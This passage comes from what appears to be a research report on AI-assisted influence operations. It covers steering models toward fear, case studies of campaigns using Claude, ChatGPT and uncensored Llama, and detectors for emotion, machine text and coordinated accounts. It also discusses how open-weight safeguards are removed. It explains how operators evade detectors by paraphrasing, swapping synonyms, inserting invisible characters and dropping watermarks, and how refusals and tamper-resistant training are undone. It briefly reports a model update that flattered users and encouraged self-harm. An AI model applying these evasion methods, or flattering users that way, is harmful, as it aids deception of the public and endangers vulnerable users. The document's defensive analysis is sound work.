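Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite both sets of articles. Models tend to change AI-written text less than human-written text, so a model that helped write the propaganda should change it less than the journalism. The three suspected Llama models did, but so did two Mistral models that the researchers had included as unsuspected comparisons, and one of those showed the strongest effect. The operators may have used Mistral models too, or the test may not be precise enough to distinguish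 the two families. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also found that the sites used AI to rewrite press articles but did not name a model.

If Recorded Future is right, CopyCop runs the same kind of small, uncensored Llama model that Diallo and colleagues steered, so its operators could probably use a fear vector. Dougan talked about fine-tuning instead, and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train on. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) had asked in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* whether propagandists would adapt smaller models, and Dougan evidently wanted to do this.

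The operators also made a more basic mistake on some sites, where they published requests for more context that the model had generated instead of a story. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Strong steering would probably make failed outputs like these more common.

### What operators asked for

Companies that host models can see users' requests directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably originated in China, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers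 the promotion of a self-described expert institute.

Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The table covers CopyCop and seven of the campaigns that used hosted models.

| Campaign | Model | What the operators wanted | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop's French sites | Probably Llama 3, possibly Mistral | Condemnation of French and Ukrainian leaders, praise for Putin | Unclear for the AI-written articles |
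| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Claude | Pro-Russian and anti-French points in local news | Category Four, with daily FM broadcasts |
| Russian state-media desks | Claude | Finished news copy, in one case with warnings about unverified claims removed | About 2,000 views for one post; some copy aired |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Claude | Campaign plans, manuals, fake personas and posts | Category Three |
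| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Claude | "Hot and aggressive" stories in simple language | Category Three |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Claude | News slanted for different audiences | Category Two |
| Chinese campaign about data centres | ChatGPT | Comments blaming data centres for household electricity costs | No evidence of meaningful spread |
| Russian promotion of the expert institute | ChatGPT | Posts with no sign of Russian authorship | Lower end of Category Three |

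The Bangladeshi operator came closest to turning up emotion. The operator wrote a program that had Claude produce batches of 15 headlines and three invented stories on emotionally charged topics. An ordinary prompt was enough to ask for a "hot and aggressive" tone. That sounds more like anger than fear, though some stories accused opponents of wanting Taliban-style rule, which could well frighten readers. Anthropic doesn't report whether the tone attracted more viewers.

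The Chinese operators used people's existing worry about electricity prices. They posed as ordinary Americans and posted their comments next to real news stories on the subject. ChatGPT refused when they asked it for inflammatory personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

Propaganda can tell a frightening story in a neutral tone. In June 2025, a CopyCop site reported that Russia was planning severe strikes on Ukrainian cities. A leftover comment at the end of the article described its tone as "objective and factual". People who run a fake news site have good reason to make it sound like a real one, and an openly alarmed style might make readers suspicious.

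The Iranian operators mostly used Claude for work that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. They used it to write operating manuals, target lists and schedules for spreading posts, and to turn government bulletins into content in six languages. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) similarly concludes that AI improved Iran's capabilities without fundamentally changing its strategy. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's *Cheap Tricks* (2025), which looked at campaigns more broadly, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. The documented benefits are therefore mostly saved labour and higher volume.

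Anthropic and OpenAI summarise conversations instead of publishing them in full, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. The reports may therefore omit some operators' requests for fear or disgust. But the companies describe operators' other instructions in detail, so they would probably have mentioned such requests if they had been central to these campaigns.

### Why steering would be hard to see

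Steering doesn't appear in these reports, but this is only weak evidence that propagandists don't use it, because steering requires a downloaded model, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not monitor.

Outside investigators would also have trouble confirming that an operator had used steering. They learnt about CopyCop's instructions because the model repeated them in its output, but a steering vector contains no words to repeat. Investigators would see only unusually emotional text, which an operator could also have produced with a prompt. They would probably need the operator's code, an admission or a leak to confirm steering.

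The same difference in visibility affects everything else that companies report. A company that hosts a model can sometimes spot a campaign before it publishes anything, but if the operator runs a downloaded model, investigators have to work from the published text, the web servers and the operator's mistakes.

Suppose 100 campaigns use hosted models and another 100 use downloaded ones. If investigators detect 40% of the first group and 4% of the second, they will report 40 campaigns that used hosted models and four that used downloaded ones. Hosted models would appear to account for 91% of campaigns when the true figure was half.

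There is some evidence of a hidden group like this. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for what officials call "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines, although both campaigns in its June report used ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), leaked internal documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects GoLaxy's public platform with DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable Chinese model, but that doesn't show which model wrote any propaganda.

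An AI company sees only part of a campaign, even when the campaign uses its hosted model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. In the Russian institute case, ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the institute's website but none of the articles on it. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation once the content goes live, so it relies on other sources to estimate reach.

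### Exposure and persuasiveness

Most propaganda studies measure how much seeing a message changes people's opinions. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the size of the audience matters more. A message's total effect depends on how many people see it and how much it changes each person's opinion. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. So an average message with a huge audience will usually have more influence than a very persuasive one with an average audience.

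The case reports fit Tappin's argument. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites and used more than 250 fake accounts to promote them. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible engagement. The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic already had an audience, because a local radio station broadcast its content every day. Anthropic found that campaigns had the widest real reach when state media distributed their work.

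CopyCop also depended on distribution. Its AI-written articles mostly made the websites look like working news outlets. Its most damaging accusations came from separately prepared material, such as fake whistleblower videos, which pro-Russian influencers then spread. Recorded Future says this material regularly attracted high engagement. But of 35 sites aimed at the United States, only six had carried the network's own stories or received any mention on social media. We can therefore learn little from the engagement about how well the AI-written articles persuaded readers, and even less about what more emotional versions would have done.

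These cases can't prove that persuasiveness is unimportant. None of the reports measured changes in opinion, and we can't tell from a campaign that failed to find readers how they would have reacted. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

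### What one more point of persuasion is worth

The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly:

$$\text{people persuaded} = \text{impressions} \times \text{share who read} \times \text{effect per reader}$$

An impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen. Suppose a message gets a million impressions, each on a different person's screen. If one person in ten reads it and it persuades five in every hundred readers, it persuades 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5,000 people. The table compares doubling the reach with using a more emotional version that persuades six readers in every hundred instead of five.

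| Version | Readers | Effect per reader | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| More emotional message | 100,000 | 6% | 6,000 |
| Ordinary message, twice the reach | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| More emotional message, twice the reach | 200,000 | 6% | 12,000 |

Doubling the reach adds 5,000 people and the extra emotion adds 1,000, so one extra point adds as many people as a 20% increase in reach. If impressions cost $5 per thousand, the original million would cost $5,000, and the operator could match the emotional gain by spending another $1,000.

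This comparison favours reach partly because it assumes that the ordinary message persuades 5% of readers, which is optimistic. The trials of AI-written messages did find average shifts of about six points on a 100-point opinion scale, but that doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. If the message persuaded only one reader in 200, or 500 people, doubling its reach would add another 500, while one extra percentage point would still add 1,000. But emotion would have to triple the message's effect to add that point, which is unlikely given how little persuasion increased in the fear-appeal experiments when fear went from moderate to high. If emotion increased the effect by a fifth, as in the table, it would add only 100 people.

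Emotion could also change how many people read the message. If a revolting opening line drove away one reader in six, the more emotional message would have about 83,300 readers and persuade 5,000 of them. The gain would then disappear. If emotion made people share the post more, the gain would grow.

Doubling impressions doubles readers only if the extra impressions reach new people. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, and estimated that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. Showing the same post twice to the same people may therefore add much less than the table suggests.

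The estimated number of people persuaded is very small for some real campaigns. Anthropic traced one Claude-written post from the Russian state-media operation to a Telegram channel, where it had about 2,090 views. Even if every view was a different person who read the whole post, a 5% effect would mean about 105 people persuaded, and one extra percentage point would add about 21.

A propagandist can, however, pursue both emotion and reach. Asking a model for a more frightening post takes almost no money or effort, while gaining a larger audience usually takes money or years of work. Someone with a large, fixed audience might therefore try emotion first. More emotional posts would have made little difference for most of the operators in these reports, who had hardly any audience.

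### Whether AI can increase exposure too

AI could also help propagandists reach more people. The Chinese operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms. One of their work reports included plans for believable everyday personas, backup accounts, paid advertising and repeated tests of which topics suited which audiences. An operator could give much of this work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. If agents make thousands of accounts cheap to run, reaching people may no longer be the main obstacle.

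So far, running more fake accounts has not reliably attracted more readers. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for political work in Malaysia. Users could choose how many artificial views a target would receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread to real communities. Artificial views don't persuade anyone directly, but they might lead a social network to show the posts to real people.

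*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a paper from May 2026, makes a broader case for scepticism. It predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even if AI becomes widespread, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. More posts would then compete for the same limited attention. The chatbot trials don't remove this problem. LSE reports that the researchers think the long, fact-filled conversations that persuaded people most may be hard to achieve in everyday life.

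But the failures in company reports probably make AI look less useful to propagandists than it is. Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience, and campaigns that avoided detection may have done better. The operators also used models less capable than today's best. Most of the Russian institute campaign's posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, which gives the operator an audience to build on if the followers are real.

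Some operators targeted specific people rather than a mass audience. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. Another operator, whom Anthropic links to officials in the United Arab Emirates, used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. A small gain in persuasion could matter much more with these audiences than with strangers reading a post, but the activist's contacts would also be more likely to notice if he suddenly sounded terrified.

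## Detection tests: finding emotionally amplified text

Software can recognise very frightening text fairly well and machine-written text under good conditions, but neither result identifies propaganda. A flood warning is frightening, and plenty of honest people write with AI. Anyone looking for amplified propaganda has four separate questions to answer:

- Does the text express fear or disgust?
- Does it use a known propaganda technique?
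- Did a machine write it?
- Is it part of a coordinated campaign?

Each question needs a different kind of detector, and a yes to one is weak evidence about the others.

### Emotion classifiers

An emotion classifier is usually a language model trained on texts labeled with emotions. It gives each new text a probability for each emotion. Diallo and colleagues found that heavily steered text is easy for these programs to classify. However, classifiers often mistake anger for disgust.

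*TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotional wording in quantitative problems, compared how human judges and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the emotions in texts. People labelled 15% of the angry texts as disgusted, and Claude did so for 44%. Both recognised at least 94% of the disgusted texts, so the opposite mistake was rare. People recognised 76% of the frightened texts. The human figures are rough because they come from only 122 texts, 20 of them angry.

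This confusion matters more because anger is more common than disgust. The GoEmotions collection has 5,682 angry comments and 881 disgusted ones. If a classifier labelled 44% of the angry comments as disgusted, it would add about 2,500 comments to the 881, and roughly three-quarters of the comments labelled "disgusted" would really be angry. Someone using it to look for disgust campaigns would mostly find angry text. Even at the human error rate, about half of the "disgusted" comments would really be angry.

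Large language models do no better on individual posts. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four models with GoEmotions' human annotators. The correlation for individual texts was 0.24 to 0.29 for disgust, 0.30 to 0.36 for anger, and 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people tend to express in obvious words. A classifier may therefore be accurate enough to show that average disgust has risen across a thousand posts, but not to support an accusation against the writer of a single post.

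### Technique classifiers

Technique classifiers detect ways of arguing, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. Most build on a 2019 collection of news articles in which annotators had marked phrases that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. In 2020, entrants in SemEval, a series of contests for language software, had to find such phrases and, as a separate task, name the technique in phrases already marked. The best F1 score for naming the technique was 0.62. SemEval's 2023 contest used 23 techniques and articles in several languages.

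*Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues, 2025) used those 23 labels to produce 134,136 AI-written attacks on government press releases, so that agencies could study them in advance. Each label records the technique the model was told to use, which may differ from the one a reader would notice.

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, made the task easier by asking only whether a sentence contained a technique, without locating the exact phrase. Their classifier scored 0.79 for appeals to fear. It did less well at counting these appeals in AI-written articles. Its agreement with three experts was between 0.45 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with one another was about 0.78. Reports of danger also use much the same words as attempts to exploit it, and the classifier flagged a factual sentence about an earthquake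 in Anchorage that mentioned many people wondering when a major quake would hit the west coast.

This classifier detected about four times as many appeals to fear in GPT-4o's propaganda as in human propaganda, and about twice as many in Mistral Small 3's. Llama 3.1 showed no reliable difference. The prompt asked for a passionate and urgent tone but did not mention fear. If these counts are roughly right, some models add plenty of fear without a steering vector, which leaves less room for a vector to add more.

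The more recent ExTax system uses techniques and emotions as clues to whether a text is disinformation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, first had four large language models check each training text for 17 features: six persuasion strategies, five emotions and six roles that a story can give people, such as aggressor or victim. The models often disagreed, so the researchers turned their votes into a graded label:

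$$y = p(1-\alpha H) + 0.5\,\alpha H$$

*p* is the share of models that found the feature, *H* measures their disagreement from 0 to 1, and α controls how much that disagreement affects the label. If all four models find fear, the label is 1. If three do, *p* is 0.75 and *H* is 0.81, and with an α of 0.2 the label is about 0.71. A smaller model then learns to predict these labels, and the system combines that model's predictions with the text itself to reach a verdict.

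ExTax scored 0.955 on social media posts and 0.797 on articles, for 0.846 overall. Its training texts were all about COVID-19, but the articles covered other subjects too, so the article score is probably a better guide to its performance on a new topic. Luo and colleagues recommend using it to help human reviewers and advise against letting it moderate content by itself.

ExTax is poorly suited to detecting disgust, which is not among its five emotions (fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness). The definition of an appeal to fear mentions repulsion, but the system merges that technique with patriotism and appeals to authority under the heading "justification". ExTax also detects only disinformation, so accurate propaganda that frightens people should go undetected even if the system works perfectly.

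### When changing the tone fools a detector

Fake news detectors often rely on tone, which makes them easy to mislead. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite true and false articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone while keeping the facts. In one test, they made true stories negative and false stories positive, and a trained detector's F1 score fell from 81 to 60 out of 100 on 90 political articles and from 74 to 58 on 1,584 celebrity gossip articles.

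They then looked at each tone separately, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the detector. These are its results for the gossip articles, calculated from the counts they published:

| Version of the articles | False articles flagged, of 792 | True articles flagged, of 792 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 267 | 159 |
| Negative | 505 | 431 |
| Positive | 438 | 401 |
| Neutral | 201 | 162 |

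The detector was poor to begin with. It seems to have treated any strong tone as a sign of falsehood. Making the articles more negative nearly doubled the number of false ones it caught, but the detector also flagged more than half of the true ones. Making false articles neutral reduced the number it caught.

This gives operators a reason to turn emotion down. Extra fear might help a false story persuade a few more readers, but it would also make a detector like this one more likely to catch it. The researchers varied only general tone, so fear and disgust could have different effects. An expert who checked ten of the negative versions also found that the rewriting had changed facts in three of them, mostly in quotations.

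As a remedy, Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrite every article in a neutral tone before judging it. On the neutral political articles, their system scored 88, compared with 83 for the best alternative. Their method removes emotion as noise, the opposite of ExTax's approach, so a false-news detector that used it would be less useful for finding emotional amplification.

### Detecting machine-written text

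Some detectors of machine text are classifiers trained on examples from people and models. Others need no examples. Binoculars, one of the best known, runs a text through two related language models and calculates a ratio:

$$B = \frac{\text{how surprising the text's words are to one model}}{\text{how surprising the two models' predictions are to each other}}$$

The ratio's denominator corrects for the subject, since text about an unusual topic is hard to predict whoever wrote it. Language models tend to produce words to which other language models assign high probability, so a low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

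Detection is nearly perfect under easy conditions. Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* on a contest to distinguish New York Times articles from imitations by six models. The winning team scored 1.0000 on F1, and 0.9531 at naming the model responsible. But the training and test texts came from the same newspaper and the same six models, and nobody had tried to disguise the imitations.

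Platforms have a harder job, because each false alarm means wrongly accusing a human writer. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, set detectors to flag only one human text in 1,000. Binoculars then caught 75.5% of unaltered machine texts, but only 41.3% of a set that also included texts altered in eleven ways. Some alterations are invisible to readers, such as replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Software can reverse these, which raised Binoculars' detection rate on the full set to 50.5%, but it can't reverse rewording. Binoculars caught 45.9% of paraphrased texts and 14.5% of those with words swapped for synonyms. Cui and colleagues' own detector caught 55.5% of the full set.

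In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts. Paraphrasing made all nine catch less AI text, though Binoculars' detection rate fell only from 74% to 68%. Replacing words with synonyms cut that rate to 30%. Unlike most earlier tests, theirs also made the same alterations to human writing. Adding invisible characters caused one detector to flag 98% of the human documents, so a few stray characters in a human-written post could get its author accused of using AI.

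Short texts are the largest problem for social media. Binoculars averages over all the words, and an average of ten words varies much more by chance than an average of 200. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured the effect at several lengths:

| Length in tokens | Machine texts caught, with about 5% false alarms | False alarms if the threshold was set for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
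| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

The plain notice about the town pool is roughly 13 tokens long. At that length, a platform can either miss nearly all machine text or wrongly accuse more than a quarter of human writers. Janga and Zhan suggest that the detector instead report that there is too little text to judge.

Detectors trained on social media do better. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), classifiers identified AI-written replies with 70–80% accuracy, and differences in emotional tone remained even after the researchers tuned the models to sound more human. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found text from smaller models easier to detect, which would be a disadvantage for an operator using an eight-billion-parameter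 model. But operators can make detection harder by fine-tuning their models. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o lowered a strong detector's accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points.

None of these tests used steered text, and steering could make text either harder or easier to detect. Mild steering might help text evade Binoculars for the same reason synonyms do, since both replace a model's likely words with less likely ones. Strong steering might make text easier to detect, because Diallo and colleagues found that vocabulary became less varied at high settings, and repetitive text is predictable. Steering could also hide or exaggerate the differences in emotional tone that distinguish AI-written replies from human ones.

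*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) uses steering vectors to detect machine-written text. At each layer of a model, it finds the direction in the activations that separates human from machine text, then measures how far a new text lies along that direction. It doesn't detect whether the model that wrote the text was steered, because the activations come from the detector's model reading the finished text.

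### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good detector makes mostly false accusations when it looks for something rare. Suppose a platform has one million posts, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are amplified propaganda. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995,000. It makes 4,500 correct flags and 49,750 false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is:

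$$\frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500 + 49{,}750} \approx 8\%$$

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal, but in practice the detector then misses more:

| Caught | False alarms | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,500 | 995 | 72% |

The last row is close to what Cui and colleagues measured for machine text. No emotion or technique classifier described above comes near it.

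Requiring a second flag from a machine-text detector would remove many false flags, but most of the remaining flags could still be wrong. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had generated or helped to write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. Suppose the same is true of ordinary posts, that a machine wrote all the amplified ones, and that the second detector performs as Binoculars did for Shill and Nandi, catching 74% of machine text and wrongly flagging 1% of human text. Then 3,330 of the 4,500 correct flags would remain, along with about 13,200 false ones, nearly all on machine-written posts. Precision would rise to only 20%. Many of the false flags would be on posts such as a flood appeal that a charity worker wrote with a chatbot.

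Even a perfect emotion classifier could not reliably identify propaganda, because people with different intentions can express the same emotion. A mother whose child fell ill after swimming may write a more frightening post about the pool than a propagandist would. If a platform hid frightening posts, it would silence people in danger first. Propagandists can also write calmly, as CopyCop did in its story about planned strikes on Ukrainian cities.

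### Detecting coordinated accounts

A platform gets stronger evidence by looking at accounts instead of single posts. Suppose the million posts come from 50,000 accounts with 20 posts each, and 250 of those accounts post only amplified text. The 90% detector would flag about 18 of the 20 posts from each of those 250 accounts, but only one from a typical ordinary account. A rule that selected accounts with at least ten flags would find nearly all 250. It would also select ordinary people who often write about danger, such as flood volunteers. If they held 1% of the other accounts, that would be about 500 accounts, twice as many as the propagandists have.

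Coordination detectors mostly analyze how accounts behave rather than the text of their posts. They compare when accounts were created, when they post, which links they share, and which devices or network addresses they use. The software connects two accounts each time their behavior matches in a way that is unlikely to be a coincidence, then searches for closely connected groups.

A single coincidence means little because there are so many pairs of accounts. With 50,000 accounts, there are about 1.25 billion pairs. If any two unrelated accounts had a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the same link in the same minute on a given day, about 1,250 pairs would do so on three particular days by chance. For five particular days, the expected number would be about 0.1, so even one such pair would be suspicious.

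Detecting coordinated accounts by their similar behavior assumes that unrelated people act independently, which they often don't. Football fans may share the same result within a minute, and a union may ask its members to post at noon, so a reviewer still has to work out whether a group is hiding who runs it. Operators can also vary their timing and use a language model to give every account different wording, which defeats software that searches for copied text. The accuracy of these detection systems is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the campaigns they missed.

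Coordination is still the most useful of the four questions for finding covert campaigns, because it concerns the deception itself. It works equally well on calm and frightening propaganda, but it can't help with an operator who needs no fake accounts, such as one whose material airs on a local radio station.

### What only the host can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record the activations while the model writes. To check for fear, it can multiply each activation by the matching number in a fear vector and add the results. In the earlier two-number example, the fear vector was (3, −2) and the unsteered activations were (2, 2), which gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2. The average fear comment, at (4, 1), gives 10. After steering at full strength, the activations were (5, 0), which gives 15. A reading far above that of ordinary frightened text would be a sign of steering.

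High readings can also have innocent causes. In Anthropic's Tylenol test, a prompt mentioning a dangerous dose raised the model's fear-related activity without any steering. A host that flagged every high reading would flag many people asking for help, so it would also need to check the requests and the account's history.

Models can learn to detect when they are being steered. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of steering with concepts that were not in its training, with no false alarms on unsteered text. A company that lets customers steer models on its servers could use this as a check. But the training also made the models easier to steer on a test of factual questions and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

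None of this works for outsiders once an operator has downloaded a model. The activations exist only in the memory of the operator's computer, not in the published post. Investigators could run the post through the same model, but they would get the activations from reading the post, which can't show how it was produced. The operator can also use a copy that was never trained to report steering.

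Watermarks have the same weakness. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, the program uses the preceding word and a secret key to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before choosing each word, and makes green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each word. A person who writes 200 words would use about 100 green ones by chance, and the probability of using 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. In a 20-word post, the same proportion is 13 green words, and the probability of at least that many by chance is about 13%, so short posts are hard to test here too.

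The program that runs the model adds the watermark. A host controls its own program, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model also controls theirs and can leave the watermark out. Building the mark into the weights would change the model itself, and whether an owner could train it out again is a separate question. Hosts can also keep a copy of everything their models write and compare suspicious posts with it, which Roy and colleagues mention as a defence against paraphrasing. Like the watermark, this covers only the host's own output.

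A watermark can be strong evidence that a particular service generated a text, but its absence proves very little, because an unmarked post may come from a person, a downloaded model, or a hosted model whose output someone later edited.

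## Tests of safeguards for open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ways of dealing with misuse. It can't see what people ask the model to do or close an account, and, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, it can't make sure that every existing copy receives a safety update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month.

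Safeguards can therefore only be built into the weights themselves or into the decision about whether and how to release them. Safeguards in downloaded weights can be removed, so at most they make misuse slower, more expensive or less convenient.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common capability index on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

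| Model | Access | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model | Downloadable | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | Downloadable | 323 | 177 |

Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index, but the gap depends on the task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, was further behind than the average.

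These indexes don't measure emotional writing, but a gap of a few months probably matters little for it. Diallo and colleagues turned up fear and disgust in an eight-billion-parameter model. Choosing among drafts made another model of that size at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Those older models would remain in circulation even if the next release had a perfect safeguard.

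### Training a model to avoid propaganda

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, whose classifiers counted appeals to fear in AI-written articles, also tested ways to stop a model from writing propaganda. The simplest was an instruction, placed before the user's request, to be a factual assistant and not produce propaganda. When the user asked GPT-4o for propaganda, the researchers' classifier labelled 99% of the articles as propaganda, with or without the instruction.

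They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 pairs of articles. Both articles in a pair had the same thesis, but one was propaganda and the other was plain. In 553 pairs the propaganda came from real websites and the model wrote the plain version, and in the other 447 it was the reverse. The researchers compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the plain articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to find the plain article more probable, relative to the propaganda, than it did before. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both jobs at once, by making this quantity as small as possible:

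$$-\log P(\text{plain}) + w\,\log\left(1+\frac{\text{odds}(\text{propaganda})}{\text{odds}(\text{plain})}\right)$$

*P* is the probability the model gives an article, averaged over its words, and the odds are *P*/(1 − *P*). The first term falls as the model gets better at imitating the plain article. The second term penalises the model for favouring the propaganda, and *w* sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is log 5, or about 1.6, if the odds of the propaganda are four times those of the plain article, and about 0.2 if they are a quarter of those odds.

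Jose and colleagues asked each version of the model for propaganda on 250 new theses:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

These are large reductions. The classifier also flagged 14.4% of the articles that the original model wrote when asked for plain ones, so SFT and ORPO brought the rate down to roughly the level of false alarms. Two people checked 50 of the ORPO articles, and one judged 49 of them free of propaganda while the other judged all 50 free of it. All three methods reduced appeals to fear, and ORPO reduced them no more than DPO did.

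The test was mild, though. The researchers used a single request for propaganda, which had not appeared in training, whereas a real operator would rephrase the request until something worked. They did not try steering the fine-tuned model or training it further. They report results only for propaganda requests, so we don't know whether the model could still write a good ghost story or an urgent flood warning. There is some reason to worry that it couldn't, because even their own classifier had trouble distinguishing between reporting a danger and exploiting it.

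This general kind of training can at least make a model refuse a blunt request. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all refused the prompt that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 obeyed. But a downloadable model's refusals only help if operators use the version that refuses, and CopyCop's operators seem to have picked models that someone else had already uncensored.

### Filtering the training data

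A developer can also remove hazardous text before training, so that the model never learns what it contains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, filtering out material related to biological threats. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Results elsewhere have been worse, and one test found a filter on gpt-oss ineffective.

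Filtering has a known gap even where it works, because a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put the relevant textbook or paper in the prompt.

That gap is most of the problem for fear and disgust, because a propagandist can paste a few frightening paragraphs into the prompt as examples (a few-shot prompt). Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering makes durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Emotional tone is much more like toxicity than like a scientific field, so filtering is unlikely to be a durable safeguard against it.

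In GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit comments that Diallo and colleagues used, about 1.5% of comments express fear. If fearful text made up the same share of a trillion-token training set, it would come to 15 billion tokens, and a filter that caught 99% of it would leave 150 million. That is thousands of times as much text as the 814 short comments behind Diallo and colleagues' fear vector, which probably held only a few tens of thousands of tokens. This is a rough estimate, since Reddit isn't typical of all training text, and nobody knows how little fearful text a model needs to learn what fear is. But a model would also learn about fear from calm text, such as a medical page on panic attacks.

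### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive further training. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model towards the unwanted behaviour, and adjusts the original so that this fine-tuning works less well.

Papers that introduce such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack these defences, even the best have held for only several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is a little smaller than it appears. For example, with 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, which is still well short of tens of thousands. The defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

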